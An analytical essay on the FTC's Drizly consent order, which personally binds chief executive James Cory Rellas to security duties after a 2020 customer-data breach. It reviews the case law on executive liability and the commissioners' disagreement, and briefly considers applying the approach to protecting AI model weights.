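# The Drizly order: binding a chief executive personally to security duties, and whether the method could protect AI model weights

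## The breach at Drizly and the agency that acted on it

The Drizly order is a settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, and Drizly, an online marketplace for alcohol, along with its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. It became final in January 2023. The case arose from a break-in in July 2020, when an intruder copied records on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC had settled with companies over poor security before, but this order was unusual because it also placed a duty on Rellas himself. For ten years, he must make sure that other companies he leads protect the consumer information they hold. A similar personal duty might also suit the heads of companies that train the most capable AI models, who would have to protect the models themselves.

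Most public information about the break-in comes from the FTC. The agency set out its account in a complaint, the document that lists its charges, and published it with the final order as *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC*. Drizly and Rellas settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge ruled on whether they were true. But Drizly had confirmed in 2020 that the theft happened.

### The company and its systems

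Drizly started in 2012 and was based in Boston. Customers used its website or apps to order alcohol from local shops, which accepted the orders and arranged delivery. By the time of the complaint, Drizly had more than 360 employees and over 4,000 partner retailers. According to the FTC, its databases held customers' names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, order histories, location data and partial payment details, as well as data bought from other companies, such as income level, marital status, ethnicity and home value. The databases also held hashed passwords, meaning that software had converted each password into a different value so that the password itself was not stored. Drizly hashed some of them with MD5, a method that specialists had long considered insecure.

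Drizly kept its customer databases on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. It kept its source code on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code in folders called repositories. Drizly required employees to access the company's repositories through their personal GitHub accounts, so its code was only as secure as the password each employee had chosen.

### The warning of 2018

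In 2018 an employee posted credentials for Drizly's AWS cloud account in a personal GitHub repository that anyone could read. Outsiders found the credentials and used Drizly's servers to mine cryptocurrency until the company noticed and changed them. The FTC did not allege that anyone took customer data in that incident.

The FTC relied heavily on this episode, though it looks minor. It alleged that Drizly and Rellas were "on notice" from then on, meaning they had been warned enough about the danger that they could no longer claim ignorance. In the FTC's view, they should have responded with policies and technical controls for every employee who could access the company's repositories.

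In 2018 the keys sat in an employee's own public repository, while in 2020 they sat in the company's repositories, which an intruder could reach only through an account with access. An executive could have learned from the first incident that staff must not post keys in public and still have missed the same risk in the company's own code. But Drizly had other warnings. GitHub advised against storing passwords and keys in repositories, and press reports since 2013 had described breaches that began that way. In 2018 the FTC published a complaint against Uber, the ride-hailing company, over a breach that, like Drizly's two years later, involved reused credentials, no second login check and AWS keys in GitHub code.

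Rellas co-founded Drizly and was its chief operating officer before he became chief executive in August 2018. The FTC did not give the month of the cryptocurrency incident, so it is unclear from the complaint which post he held at the time. The agency also did not describe how he personally learned of the incident. The allegation is stronger for the nearly two years that followed, when he ran the company and the weaknesses remained.

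### How the intruder got in

The security gap behind the breach dated from April 2018, four months before Rellas took over, when Drizly gave one of its executives access to its GitHub repositories for a one-day hackathon, an event at which people write software together. He never looked at the repositories again. Drizly did not withdraw his access afterwards, even when he moved to a different Drizly subsidiary at the beginning of 2020.

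The FTC found that his GitHub password had seven characters, all letters and numbers, and that he also used it for other personal accounts. GitHub offered multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, but he had not turned it on and Drizly did not require it. Drizly also did not use single sign-on, which would have routed GitHub logins through the company's own controls.

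In early July 2020 an intruder logged in to the executive's GitHub account using login details that had leaked in an unrelated breach. The account had access to a repository of Drizly's source code, which could help an attacker find flaws in the software. Drizly's employees had also stored AWS and database credentials alongside the code. The intruder used these credentials to change the security settings of Drizly's AWS account, gaining unrestricted access to the production environment, the live systems that ran the marketplace, including its databases of user information. The intruder then copied out the User Table, which held more than 2.5 million records.

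None of these steps required an unusual technique, and the FTC argued that cheap, familiar measures would have stopped them. It named regular reviews of who has access, multifactor authentication for everyone who can reach the code, and automatic scanning of repositories for stored credentials, and said that any one of these would probably have prevented the breach. This is easy to believe of the first two. A review would have closed the forgotten account, and a second login check would have made the leaked password useless on its own. Scanning is a little less certain, since an intruder without the keys would still have had the source code and could have searched it for another way in. According to the FTC, Drizly concluded in its own analyses after the breach that it had lacked a formal security program and neglected basic precautions.

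Drizly did not detect the theft as it happened. The FTC alleged that the company learned of it only from media and social media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale on the dark web. Drizly, however, said at the time that it had discovered the hack on 13 July and quickly tightened its security, according to CBS News' *Drizly Data Breach* (2020), a report by CNN. Both accounts could be true if someone had posted about the sale before that date. But SiliconANGLE's *For sale on the dark web* (2020) dates the first news of a possible breach to 27 July, two weeks later, and the FTC did not date the reports it referred to.

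Saryu Nayyar, the head of a security firm, gave a third date that fits neither version, telling SiliconANGLE that the data had been on sale since mid-February 2020, months before the July break-in that the FTC described. Either there was an earlier theft or one of the dates is wrong, and the settlement did not resolve which. Drizly and the seller also disagreed about what was stolen. Drizly told customers that the hacker had obtained email addresses, dates of birth, hashed passwords and some delivery addresses, and denied any loss of financial information, while the seller advertised valid credit card numbers.

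### The FTC and Section 5

The FTC describes its two missions as protecting competition and consumers. It covers most of the economy, with exceptions such as banks and non-profit organisations. By law it has five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. They vote on whether to bring a complaint or accept a settlement, as Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026) explains. When the Drizly case came up, the commissioners were Lina Khan, who was the chair, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, Christine Wilson and Alvaro Bedoya, and the fifth seat was vacant.

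The agency has changed since 2022, when a president could legally dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump removed Slaughter in 2025 without any such cause, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the protection was unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. Greenberg Traurig noted that only two commissioners were in office by November 2026.

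The agency's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

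Section 5 does not mention passwords or databases, so the FTC applies its general words to poor security, and the Drizly complaint is a typical example. As evidence of injury, the FTC cited the sale of the stolen records on two dark-web forums and the fraud and identity theft that such sales contribute to. Customers could not have avoided the harm, because they had no way of knowing how Drizly guarded their data. On the third part of the test, the agency argued that the missing measures would have cost little. The deception charge rested on Drizly's privacy policy, which from 2016 had assured customers that the company used standard and commercially reasonable security practices. The complaint named Rellas as well as the company.

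A company that receives such a complaint can fight it before an administrative law judge, a judge who sits within the agency, and afterwards in a federal court of appeals. Or it can settle. In a settlement the accused sign a consent agreement, in which they accept a binding order and give up the right to have a court review it, but do not admit liability. The FTC then invites public comment, normally for thirty days, before it decides whether to make the order final. The result is a consent order. (The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has signalled a move away from in-house proceedings and towards the federal courts, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026).)

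Drizly paid no fine for the breach itself. The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly — and its CEO — for cybersecurity failures* attributes this to limits on the FTC's powers. The order matters because, once it is final, anyone who breaks it owes a civil penalty for each violation, up to a maximum that stood at $46,517 when the FTC announced the settlement.

### From the breach to the final order

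Uber completed its purchase of Drizly for about $1.1 billion on 13 October 2021, between the breach and the settlement, and Rellas stayed on as chief executive. In 2018 the FTC had held up Uber's own breach as a warning, which Drizly failed to heed. Noting this connection, Slaughter compared the two companies to a matryoshka doll in her statement on the case, printed in the FTC's *Drizly, LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2022).

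The FTC announced the complaint and proposed order on 24 October 2022. The vote was 4-0, although Wilson dissented from the decision to name Rellas. A Drizly spokesperson told The Record that the company took privacy and security seriously and was happy to put the incident behind it. The public had until 1 December to comment, and the FTC reported receiving no substantive comments. It issued the final order on 9 January 2023, again by a 4-0 vote.

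The FTC's order required Drizly to delete customer data it did not need, publish a schedule for deleting the rest, and run an information security program (a written and maintained set of risk assessments, safeguards, tests and responsible staff). An outside assessor would check the program every two years. Rellas must ensure that any other business handling information from 25,000 or more consumers has a program of this kind if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security.

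In January 2024, not long after the order, Uber announced that it was closing Drizly, as Morris (2024) reported in *Uber's $1 billion bet on delivery app Drizly is getting shuttered*. Rellas's duty does not depend on Drizly's survival and runs until January 2033.

### Model weights

Drizly had customer records to protect. The corresponding asset at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, is the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training and that determine how it responds to what a user types. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who copies the weight files and has suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

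A theft of weights therefore does a different kind of damage from a theft of customer data. The Drizly breach harmed the people whose data was taken, mostly by exposing them to a risk of fraud. A thief who takes weights has a working copy of the product, which a competitor could put into service at negligible cost, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out. The developer cannot change a stolen copy as it could a leaked password. The harm can also reach people who never dealt with the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could use a small amount of further training to strip out safeguards, such as a model's refusal of certain requests, and pass the altered model on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves would lack the incentives that now push developers towards caution, because they would have no reputation or business to protect.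 These dangers remain a forecast, since the same report found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

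## When a chief executive can be charged for a company's security failure

Section 5 applies to people as well as companies, so the FTC can bring a case against an executive personally. It must connect the executive to the company's violation, and federal appeals courts have established over several decades what connection is enough. They require less than one might expect, particularly when the FTC seeks to govern the executive's future conduct rather than obtain money.

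### What the FTC has to prove

Judge Wood (1989) set out a much-cited version of the test in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amy Travel Service, Inc*, a case before the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Thomas McCann and James Weiland owned a group of companies that sold "vacation passports" by telephone for about $300. The sales pitch led people to believe that this was the price of the whole trip, but they also had to buy an airfare, which turned out to be the most expensive coach fare available. Under the test, the FTC must first show that the company broke the law. It must then show that the individual either took part directly in the practices or had authority to control them. An active role in running the business and making its policy, including the duties of a corporate officer, can be evidence of that authority.

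In the Amy Travel case, the trial court had also ordered the defendants to repay $6.6 million. McCann and Weiland argued that the FTC should have to prove bad faith before it could make individuals pay. They pointed out that the earlier decisions the FTC relied on, where intent did not matter, had only ordered people to stop doing something. Judge Wood accepted the distinction but did not require the FTC to prove an intent to defraud. To make an individual pay, the FTC must show that the person knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to whether they were true, or thought fraud highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

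The court held both men responsible even though neither had made the sales calls. They had written the scripts, hired the staff and read the sales reports, and they knew that many customers were complaining and disputing the charges on their credit cards. Lawyers had reviewed the scripts, but the court held that this was no defence.

Courts at that time ordered repayments under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC obtain money, so the agency now has to rely on narrower powers to recover it. The decision did not change which individuals can be held liable.

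The D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, distinguished orders for money from orders about conduct most clearly in *POM Wonderful v. FTC*. POM sold pomegranate juice and supplements, and advertised that they could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC had acted through its own in-house proceedings and issued an order that restricted future health claims without demanding money, so the case matches Drizly more closely than Amy Travel does. The order also named Matthew Tupper, POM's president from 2005 to 2011, who objected that the FTC had not proved he knew the advertisements were misleading. The court answered that the FTC has to prove knowledge only when it seeks money. For an order about conduct, the Act imposes strict liability, so a person can be liable without having known or intended anything wrong.

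Tupper made two other arguments that matter for someone in Rellas's position. He said that Lynda Resnick, whom the FTC had also held liable, had the "final say" on the advertisements. The court found no decision that limited liability to the person with the final say. Tupper had edited advertising copy, managed the marketing team day to day and had the power to hire and fire its head. He also said that an order against him was pointless because he had retired. The court agreed that an order may be inappropriate if nothing suggests that the person will break the law again. But the FTC had found a deliberate and consistent course of conduct, and nothing guaranteed that Tupper would stay away from POM or other companies selling food or supplements. This reasoning would also support an order that follows an executive to a new employer.

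Kristy Ross made the most direct attempt to narrow the test. She was a vice-president of Innovative Marketing, which sold "scareware". Its advertisements told people that a scan had found viruses or illegal pornography on their computers, though no scan had taken place, and then offered them security software. The other defendants settled or lost by default, while Ross went to trial. The trial judge barred her from similar marketing and held her liable for $163 million. On appeal, she asked the Fourth Circuit to borrow a stricter rule from securities law, which would have required the FTC to prove that she controlled the specific practices and failed to act while aware of apparent fraud. She argued that without this rule, courts could punish people for being enthusiastic and good at their jobs.

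Writing for a unanimous panel in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kristy Ross*, Judge Davis (2014) rejected the proposal because it would often leave the FTC with an order against the corporation alone, while the people responsible escaped. The FTC did not have to link Ross to particular advertisements, because the test was whether she had authority to control the company's practices. The evidence linked her to them anyway. She had approved designs, bought advertising space, threatened to fine a department for unfinished work, and told a colleague to "add aggression" to a batch of about thirty advertisements.

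The Ross and POM decisions are not fully consistent. In Ross, Judge Davis listed knowledge as part of the test for individual liability and did not limit it to cases about money, so a literal reader could conclude that the FTC must always prove it. I think POM is the safer guide, because the defendant in Ross faced an injunction and a money judgment together, and the court had no reason to treat them separately.

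Christine Wilson, the commissioner who opposed naming Rellas, read the law the same way. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, Wilson (2022) cited the Ross decision for the rule that direct participation or authority to control is enough for an order about conduct. She treated knowledge as an additional requirement for an order to pay money. The Drizly order took no money from Rellas, so on this reading the FTC needed to show only his authority.

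### The allegations against Rellas

The FTC followed the wording of the test closely. It alleged that Rellas, alone or with others, "had the authority to control, or participated in" the practices in the complaint, and it repeated this allegation about Drizly's information security practices in particular. Because the allegation used "or", the FTC did not have to choose between authority to control and participation. But the FTC described nothing that Rellas himself had done to the company's systems, so its case against him rested on his authority and what he had failed to do with it.

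According to the FTC, Rellas, the chief executive, had neither set up reasonable security practices nor properly delegated the job to someone else. Its evidence was that he had hired senior executives for finance, legal affairs, marketing, retail, human resources, product and analytics, but none responsible for the security of customers' information.

The list is good evidence of Rellas's authority, because it shows that he could create and fill senior posts, but it is weaker evidence of bad security. A company of Drizly's size might reasonably give the work to an experienced engineer below the top rank, and the FTC did not allege that nobody at Drizly worked on security. In a statement printed with the FTC's analysis of the order, its chair, Lina Khan, described the complaint as alleging that Drizly had not hired a qualified employee responsible for data security. That goes further than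 the complaint, which refers only to a senior executive.

The law firm WSGR read Rellas's failure to appoint a senior security official as the main allegation against him, and suggested that companies appoint one to reduce the risk to their chief executives. Doing so would answer a charge of failing to delegate, but the chief executive would still fall within the legal test, because whoever can appoint and dismiss the head of security has authority over security. Similarly, Tupper's power to dismiss the head of marketing counted against him.

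The FTC also alleged that the 2018 cryptocurrency incident had put Rellas on notice. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the agency need not prove knowledge, it did not need this allegation to obtain its order. But Rellas could have fought the case and argued, as Tupper did, that there was no reason to expect further violations. The allegation could then have helped the FTC, because leaving a known weakness alone for nearly two years justifies a long order better than a single mistake does.

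Wilson pointed out that the FTC did not allege that Rellas oversaw data security from day to day, had any expertise in it, or was responsible for decisions about security policies, procedures or programs. The FTC would have struggled to prove that he took part directly without such facts. They would have mattered much less for proving that he had authority, because a chief executive can have authority over a subject he neither understands nor follows.

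### The stronger facts in InfoTrax

The FTC had already bound a chief executive in an earlier security case, and it said more there about his own role. InfoTrax Systems, a Utah company, ran software for businesses that sell through networks of individual distributors. According to the FTC's *InfoTrax Systems, L.C. and Mark Rawlins; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2019), the company stored personal information on more than eleven million people, and intruders reached the records of over a million of them in 2016. InfoTrax had kept Social Security numbers, payment card details and passwords in readable text, and had no adequate way to detect intruders.

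Mark Rawlins had founded InfoTrax and was its chief executive at the time. In its complaint, the FTC described his authority and participation in much the same words it later used for Rellas, but it added that he had studied computer science, spent eighteen years at a software company, and reviewed and approved InfoTrax's security policies. In her Drizly statement, Wilson quoted the rest of the passage, in which the FTC said that he regularly discussed data security with clients and was involved in the company's long-term security strategy.

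On those facts, a court could have found that Rawlins took part directly in the security practices, without relying on his title. Against Rellas, the FTC alleged only the formula and the missing appointment. The difference might not change the result under a test that authority alone satisfies, but the FTC named Rellas while alleging less personal involvement than it had alleged against Rawlins three years earlier.

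The FTC's *In the Matter of InfoTrax Systems, L.C., and Mark Rawlins* also extends the duty to run a security program beyond the company, to any business that Rawlins controls except a campground in Nevada. Rellas's duty is broader in one respect, because it can arise from a job as chief executive even if he owns none of the company. The InfoTrax order became final in January 2020, according to Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with InfoTrax for Failure to Safeguard Consumer Data*. Rawlins settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so his case produced no court ruling on the test either.

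### Who made the false statements

The FTC was inconsistent about whether it held Rellas responsible for deception as well as unfairness. In the first of the complaint's two counts, on unfair security practices, the FTC charged "Respondents", its term for Drizly and Rellas together. The second count concerns the assurances in Drizly's privacy policy. Its heading refers to Drizly's deceptive statements, but in the text below, the FTC again charged "Respondents" with making them.

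In its analysis for public comment, the FTC attributed the unreasonable security practices to both respondents, but the false statements only to "Corporate Respondent", meaning Drizly. In her statement, Khan also attributed the misrepresentations to Drizly.

The complaint is the formal charge, so on paper Rellas faced both counts. The FTC cautioned that its analysis was not an official interpretation of the complaint, and the analysis contains at least one obvious mistake, a reference to Drizly's sale of "dealer management system software", which has nothing to do with alcohol delivery. Without other support, the analysis would be a poor basis for overriding the complaint.

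The order does support it, however. Its ban on misrepresentation applies to the company and to officers, employees and others who act with it and know of the order. Rellas came under the ban only as an officer of Drizly, so it would not follow him to another company. His personal duty concerns security programs, which correspond to the unfairness count. The plural in the second count may just be loose drafting, but whatever its cause, the FTC did not personally restrict what Rellas may tell customers.

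### Why most chief executives would meet the test

A chief executive ordinarily has authority over a company's practices, because he makes policy, allocates money and can usually replace the people in charge of security. Once the FTC has shown that the company's security was unlawful, it does not have to trace the failure to a particular decision he made. To get an order about conduct, it also does not have to prove that he knew of the failure. Wilson concluded that this standard could reach the chief executives of most companies the FTC brings cases against. The commissioners disagreed about whether the agency should use so broad a power.

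An executive whose board or parent company had taken over security decisions could still deny that he had the authority. Any executive could also defend the company's practices, since he can't be held liable unless the company committed a violation. The second defence would be more useful to most executives.

A court might also hesitate to extend the test from advertising to security. McCann, Weiland, Tupper and Ross had all worked on the sales material that deceived people, and anyone who reads a script or an advertisement can see what it claims. A security failure is often an omission, such as not closing an old account, and a chief executive may never see the system in which it happened. Rellas could have argued that general authority should not be enough, and that a court should look for some personal part in the failure. The FTC could have answered that courts had already refused to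 require a link to particular acts, and that a chief executive is the person best placed to make sure that somebody does the work. The FTC would probably have won this argument under existing law. Judge Davis counted the First Circuit, which covers Drizly's home city of Boston, among the courts that had adopted the same test.

Because the case settled, no judge decided whether authority over a company is enough to make a chief executive personally answerable for its security. To issue the complaint, the FTC needed only "reason to believe" that Drizly and Rellas had broken the law, which is much less than proof at a trial. The order does include a finding that Rellas "formulates, directs, or controls" Drizly's policies, acts or practices, but the finding does not mention security, and nobody tested the evidence for it in a hearing. Rellas is bound because he agreed to the order, but a chief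 executive who refused to settle could contest every step of the FTC's case, including whether authority is enough. The FTC could not cite the Drizly order as a court ruling on that question.

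## The commissioners' disagreement over naming Rellas

The FTC may name an executive who meets the legal test, but it does not have to. Naming makes the executive a party to the case, so the complaint contains allegations against them and the order binds them personally. Commissioners Wilson and Slaughter had disagreed about how to use this power since before the Drizly case, though both treated it as discretionary.

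In April 2020 the FTC settled with Progressive Leasing, which offered rent-to-own plans for goods such as furniture and phones and, according to the agency, misled shoppers about the total price. The company agreed to pay $175 million, and the FTC did not name its chief executive. Slaughter argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2020) that it should have. Wilson answered in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2020) that naming the head of a large, established company would "only rarely be necessary". By October, in the speech *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2020), she had strengthened this to "only rarely (if ever)".

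Two years later, Slaughter was in the majority on Drizly and only Wilson objected. Axios' *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach* noted that the FTC rarely named executives in privacy and security cases, and did so more often in cases about fraud and misleading advertising. CyberScoop's *FTC holds alcohol delivery app Drizly and its CEO liable* called Drizly the first privacy and security case in which the FTC had named an executive, but the agency had already named Mark Rawlins of InfoTrax in 2019.

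### Whether the order needed Rellas

Wilson supported the complaint against Drizly and the security program the order required. She pointed out that Drizly had to build that program whoever ran the company, so naming Rellas added nothing to the company's obligations. She was right as far as protecting Drizly's own customers was concerned.

The majority also considered the customers of other companies. Khan and Bedoya (2022), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan Joined by Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, wrote that executives "sometimes bounce from company to company" despite blemishes on their records, and that the order would therefore follow Rellas if he left. An order against Drizly alone could not have followed him. Drizly's later closure helped their argument, because the company's own security program then had little left to protect.

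But Khan and Bedoya offered little evidence of a general problem. Their only example was an article about Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, whose troubles there had nothing to do with data security. They wrote that executives "sometimes" move between companies, which the FTC changed to "frequently" in its press release. Nothing in the press release or the statement indicated that Rellas was about to leave Drizly or had neglected security anywhere else.

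Wilson accepted that some cases require naming an individual. Many companies the FTC pursues are small and closely held, and are effectively the "alter egos" of the people who run them. Some fraudsters also close one company and open another to stay ahead of the authorities. An order against the company alone achieves little in such cases. In a statement on another case, ITMedia, Wilson said she had supported complaints against numerous company principals, including Martin Shkreli, whom the agency accused of scheming to preserve a monopoly over a life-saving drug. She agreed to name a lawyer in ITMedia because he had often acted as a business manager, according to JD Supra.

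The FTC names a fraudster who hides behind a series of companies because an order on the old company stops working once he moves on. The same reason applies to an honest executive who changes jobs. The FTC did not accuse Rellas of closing businesses to escape the law, and Uber owned Drizly by the time of the settlement. A fraudster changes companies in order to do the same thing again, while a careless executive might repeat his mistake or might have learned from a very public breach. To justify an order that would follow Rellas, the FTC therefore needed some reason to expect him to repeat the mistake, and its strongest reason was the 2018 warning.

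### What the head of a company this size should know

Wilson next objected that the FTC had alleged little about what Rellas knew of the security failures, and that he had little part in them. She wrote that chief executives deal with a great many issues, and that she would expect those at most large companies to have no direct knowledge of the practices the FTC investigates.

Drizly was not large in this sense, with just over 360 employees when the FTC wrote its complaint. In her October 2020 speech, Wilson quoted Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that compliance with a privacy settlement would take "more than a thousand people", nearly three times Drizly's staff. Her Drizly statement also used the case as a lesson for technology start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about large companies.

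Wilson's objection is convincing about the forgotten GitHub account, because the chief executive of a company this size could easily not know that a colleague still had access to the source code after a hackathon. It is weak about the missing appointment, because Rellas had hired his senior executives and could hardly have been unaware that none of them was responsible for security. Neither of her two categories fits Drizly well, since the company was too big to be Rellas's alter ego and too small for him to be a distant figure.

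Khan and Bedoya replied that protecting data only becomes more important as a company grows. This is true, because a larger company usually holds more records. But it does not answer Wilson's point, since the head of a larger company also knows less about what happens in each part of it.

A better reply is that a chief executive may not know about security problems because he failed to put anyone in charge of finding them. A capable head of security would tell him about weaknesses, and he would then have to decide what to do about them. If the FTC named only executives who knew about a problem, it would treat those who appointed nobody more gently than those who appointed someone capable.

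Without a personal order, an executive who delegates badly may also face few consequences. At Drizly, the customers bore the risk of fraud, and the company, by then owned by Uber, had to pay for the new security program. The FTC could not fine anyone for a first offence. In her Progressive Leasing statement, Wilson argued that chief executives remain accountable to their boards, their shareholders and the market even when the FTC does not name them. But Rellas was still chief executive after the breach, the sale and the investigation. The breach may have hurt him in other ways, for instance by lowering the sale price, but there is no sign that his board or the market held him to account.

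Wilson had also said in 2020 that she considered whether a chief executive had taken steps to make the company obey the law. She saw no need to name one who had personally helped build a strong compliance program. By that measure Rellas was a reasonable candidate to be named, since the FTC alleged that Drizly lacked adequate written security standards, did not train its staff in them and did not regularly assess its risks. In her Drizly statement, Wilson repeated her first two factors from 2020, necessity and participation, but not this one.

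### Who decides what deserves a chief executive's attention

Wilson also thought the FTC was interfering in how companies are run. By naming Rellas, she wrote, the agency had signalled that it would replace companies' judgement about their priorities with its own. In her view, chief executives have hundreds of issues to deal with, and companies are better placed than regulators to judge which risks need a chief executive's regular attention.

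Khan and Bedoya described this argument unfairly. They said Wilson wanted the chief executives of large companies to be free to decide "whether or not to pay attention" to data security. Wilson had argued that companies should decide whether a risk needed the chief executive's regular attention or could go to someone else. She did not say that anyone could ignore security, and she added that the government would hold companies accountable when they judged wrongly, as she had just voted to do with Drizly.

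The paraphrase does raise a practical difficulty, though, because a chief executive largely decides for the company what he should attend to. The board can correct him, but it depends on him for much of what it knows.

Khan and Bedoya's main reply was that running a big company does not excuse anyone for putting legal duties behind other priorities. Wilson would have agreed that Drizly had a binding duty to provide reasonable security. The commissioners disagreed about whether a company's breach of that duty should also lead to an order against its chief executive, and the fact that the duty is binding does not settle that question.

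A better argument against leaving the choice to companies is that a company weighing a security risk has every reason to count the harm to itself and much less reason to count the harm to its customers, who cannot see how well it guards their data. Wilson recognised part of this problem in her October 2020 speech, when she supported a federal privacy law because technology companies know far more than their users about what happens to the users' data. In Drizly she again said that Congress should act, this time with a data security law that would tell executives and boards what to prioritise. Her position was consistent, but no such law existed, and the FTC had to decide what to do about Drizly under the general wording of Section 5.

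Wilson also pointed out in a footnote that the order did not address what would happen if a board, another owner or a more senior executive made it impossible for Rellas to comply. The majority did not answer this in their statements. The gap is serious for Rellas, who might take a job in which others control the budget. But the objection is to how the FTC drafted the duty, and the agency could have met it by adding a clause, without removing him from the case.

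### What executives would learn from it

Slaughter's statement on Drizly, which the FTC printed with its analysis, has only one sentence about naming Rellas. She wrote that naming him would help ensure that corporate leaders took their duty to protect customer information seriously. Khan and Bedoya likewise wrote that holding individuals accountable gives companies and their officers a better incentive to obey the law. All three wanted to influence executives at other companies.

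This explains much of their disagreement with Wilson about whether naming Rellas was necessary. Wilson mainly asked whether naming him was necessary to fix the problems at Drizly. In her Progressive Leasing dissent, Slaughter had asked whether a settlement would repair the harm, stop the same company from offending again and discourage others. An order that doesn't name Rellas can therefore pass Wilson's test but fail Slaughter's. But Slaughter's test depends on whether other executives change their behaviour, and in 2022 the majority offered no evidence that they would.

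Wilson thought they might change it for the worse. She had been making this point since 2019, when, according to Nylen (2019), *Individual liability 'key focus' for FTC, Wilson says*, she called individual accountability a "key focus" but warned of "unintended consequences". In 2020 she warned that if the FTC named executives who had worked hard on compliance, others might decide it was safer to stay uninvolved, or might spend too much time on compliance and neglect the business. Either way, conscientious people might refuse to run the risky companies that needed them most.

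Slaughter replied that executives can't escape liability by avoiding knowledge, because the law treats reckless indifference and deliberate avoidance as knowledge. She also pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally answerable for their companies' financial reports. If personal liability deterred people from taking these jobs, companies should have struggled to fill them after the law passed, and she had seen no evidence that they had.

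The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley is useful but imperfect. Accountants have detailed standards for financial reports, so an executive can find out fairly precisely what the law expects. The FTC required "reasonable" security of Drizly and faulted Rellas for not "properly" delegating it, but did not explain what proper delegation would have involved. An executive who hired a qualified head of security, gave that person a budget and still suffered a breach could not be sure that the FTC would not name them. Wilson's fear is more plausible for such an executive than for Rellas, because the FTC alleged that Rellas had not appointed anyone senior to run security.

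Slaughter's criteria also gave mixed results for Rellas. In 2020 she had looked at a leader's knowledge and involvement, whether the violations ran through a core part of the business, and the company's culture. Progressive Leasing had received tens of thousands of complaints, and she regarded its deceptive tactics as its whole business model. Drizly made its money by helping shops sell alcohol, and poor security only saved it some expense. But the company had no formal security program and had suffered an earlier incident. Slaughter did not say how she weighed these facts.

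### Why the FTC did not name Mark Zuckerberg

Three years before Drizly, the FTC had to decide whether to name a far more powerful chief executive, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Since 2012, an FTC order had barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The agency opened an investigation in 2018 after news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion. The FTC did not name Zuckerberg, and it released Facebook's officers and directors from claims over past violations of the 2012 order.

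Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, defended the settlement for the majority. They concluded that it gave the public more than the FTC could reasonably expect to win in court. In their view, critics who wanted Zuckerberg named were putting "optics over substance", because the order constrained him anyway. He had to certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy program complied with the order, and he risked civil and criminal penalties for certifying falsely. A new committee of the board would also oversee privacy.

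In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) supported charging officers who had taken a meaningful part in unlawful conduct or "negligently turned a blind eye" to it. Zuckerberg controlled nearly 60% of Facebook's voting shares, and Chopra found it hard to imagine that the company had made the central decisions without him. Chopra believed that the FTC already had enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg, but he also wanted a fuller investigation. The majority had cited no deposition (testimony under oath) from Zuckerberg or any other officer. Slaughter also dissented and would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*.

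Chopra also accused the agency of treating executives unequally. He wrote that it routinely investigated and charged the leaders of small firms, and he listed three recent privacy cases in which it had named individuals. In the Facebook affair, it charged the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica but released Facebook's officers from liability. Common Dreams (2019) quoted a Washington Post report that the FTC had first wanted more direct liability for Zuckerberg but settled for less after Facebook fiercely resisted. If that account is right, Zuckerberg avoided such liability partly because his company could afford a long fight.

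The FTC named the head of Drizly, a fairly small company, after declining to name the head of Facebook, which had $55.8 billion in annual revenue. Different majorities made the two decisions, so the contrast does not by itself show that commissioners favoured the larger company. Slaughter was the only member of the Drizly majority who had voted on Facebook, and she had wanted to sue Zuckerberg. Wilson, who opposed naming Rellas, had also opposed naming Zuckerberg.

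Wilson's votes are harder to reconcile with her factors. If knowledge and participation matter, the case for naming Zuckerberg was much stronger than the case for naming Rellas. Facebook was already under an order, and Chopra cited a press report that for a time the company could not ban an app without Zuckerberg's personal approval. To defend leaving him out, Wilson has to rely on her other factor, necessity, and on the certifications as a substitute for naming him. In December 2019 she said the certifications were already focusing the attention of Facebook's managers and employees, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Probe Should Look to Privacy, FTC Democrat Urges States*. This was her own impression, and she had voted for the settlement. Chopra thought the certifications were too weak because Zuckerberg had to confirm only that Facebook had followed the required procedures and that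 he knew of no material violation.

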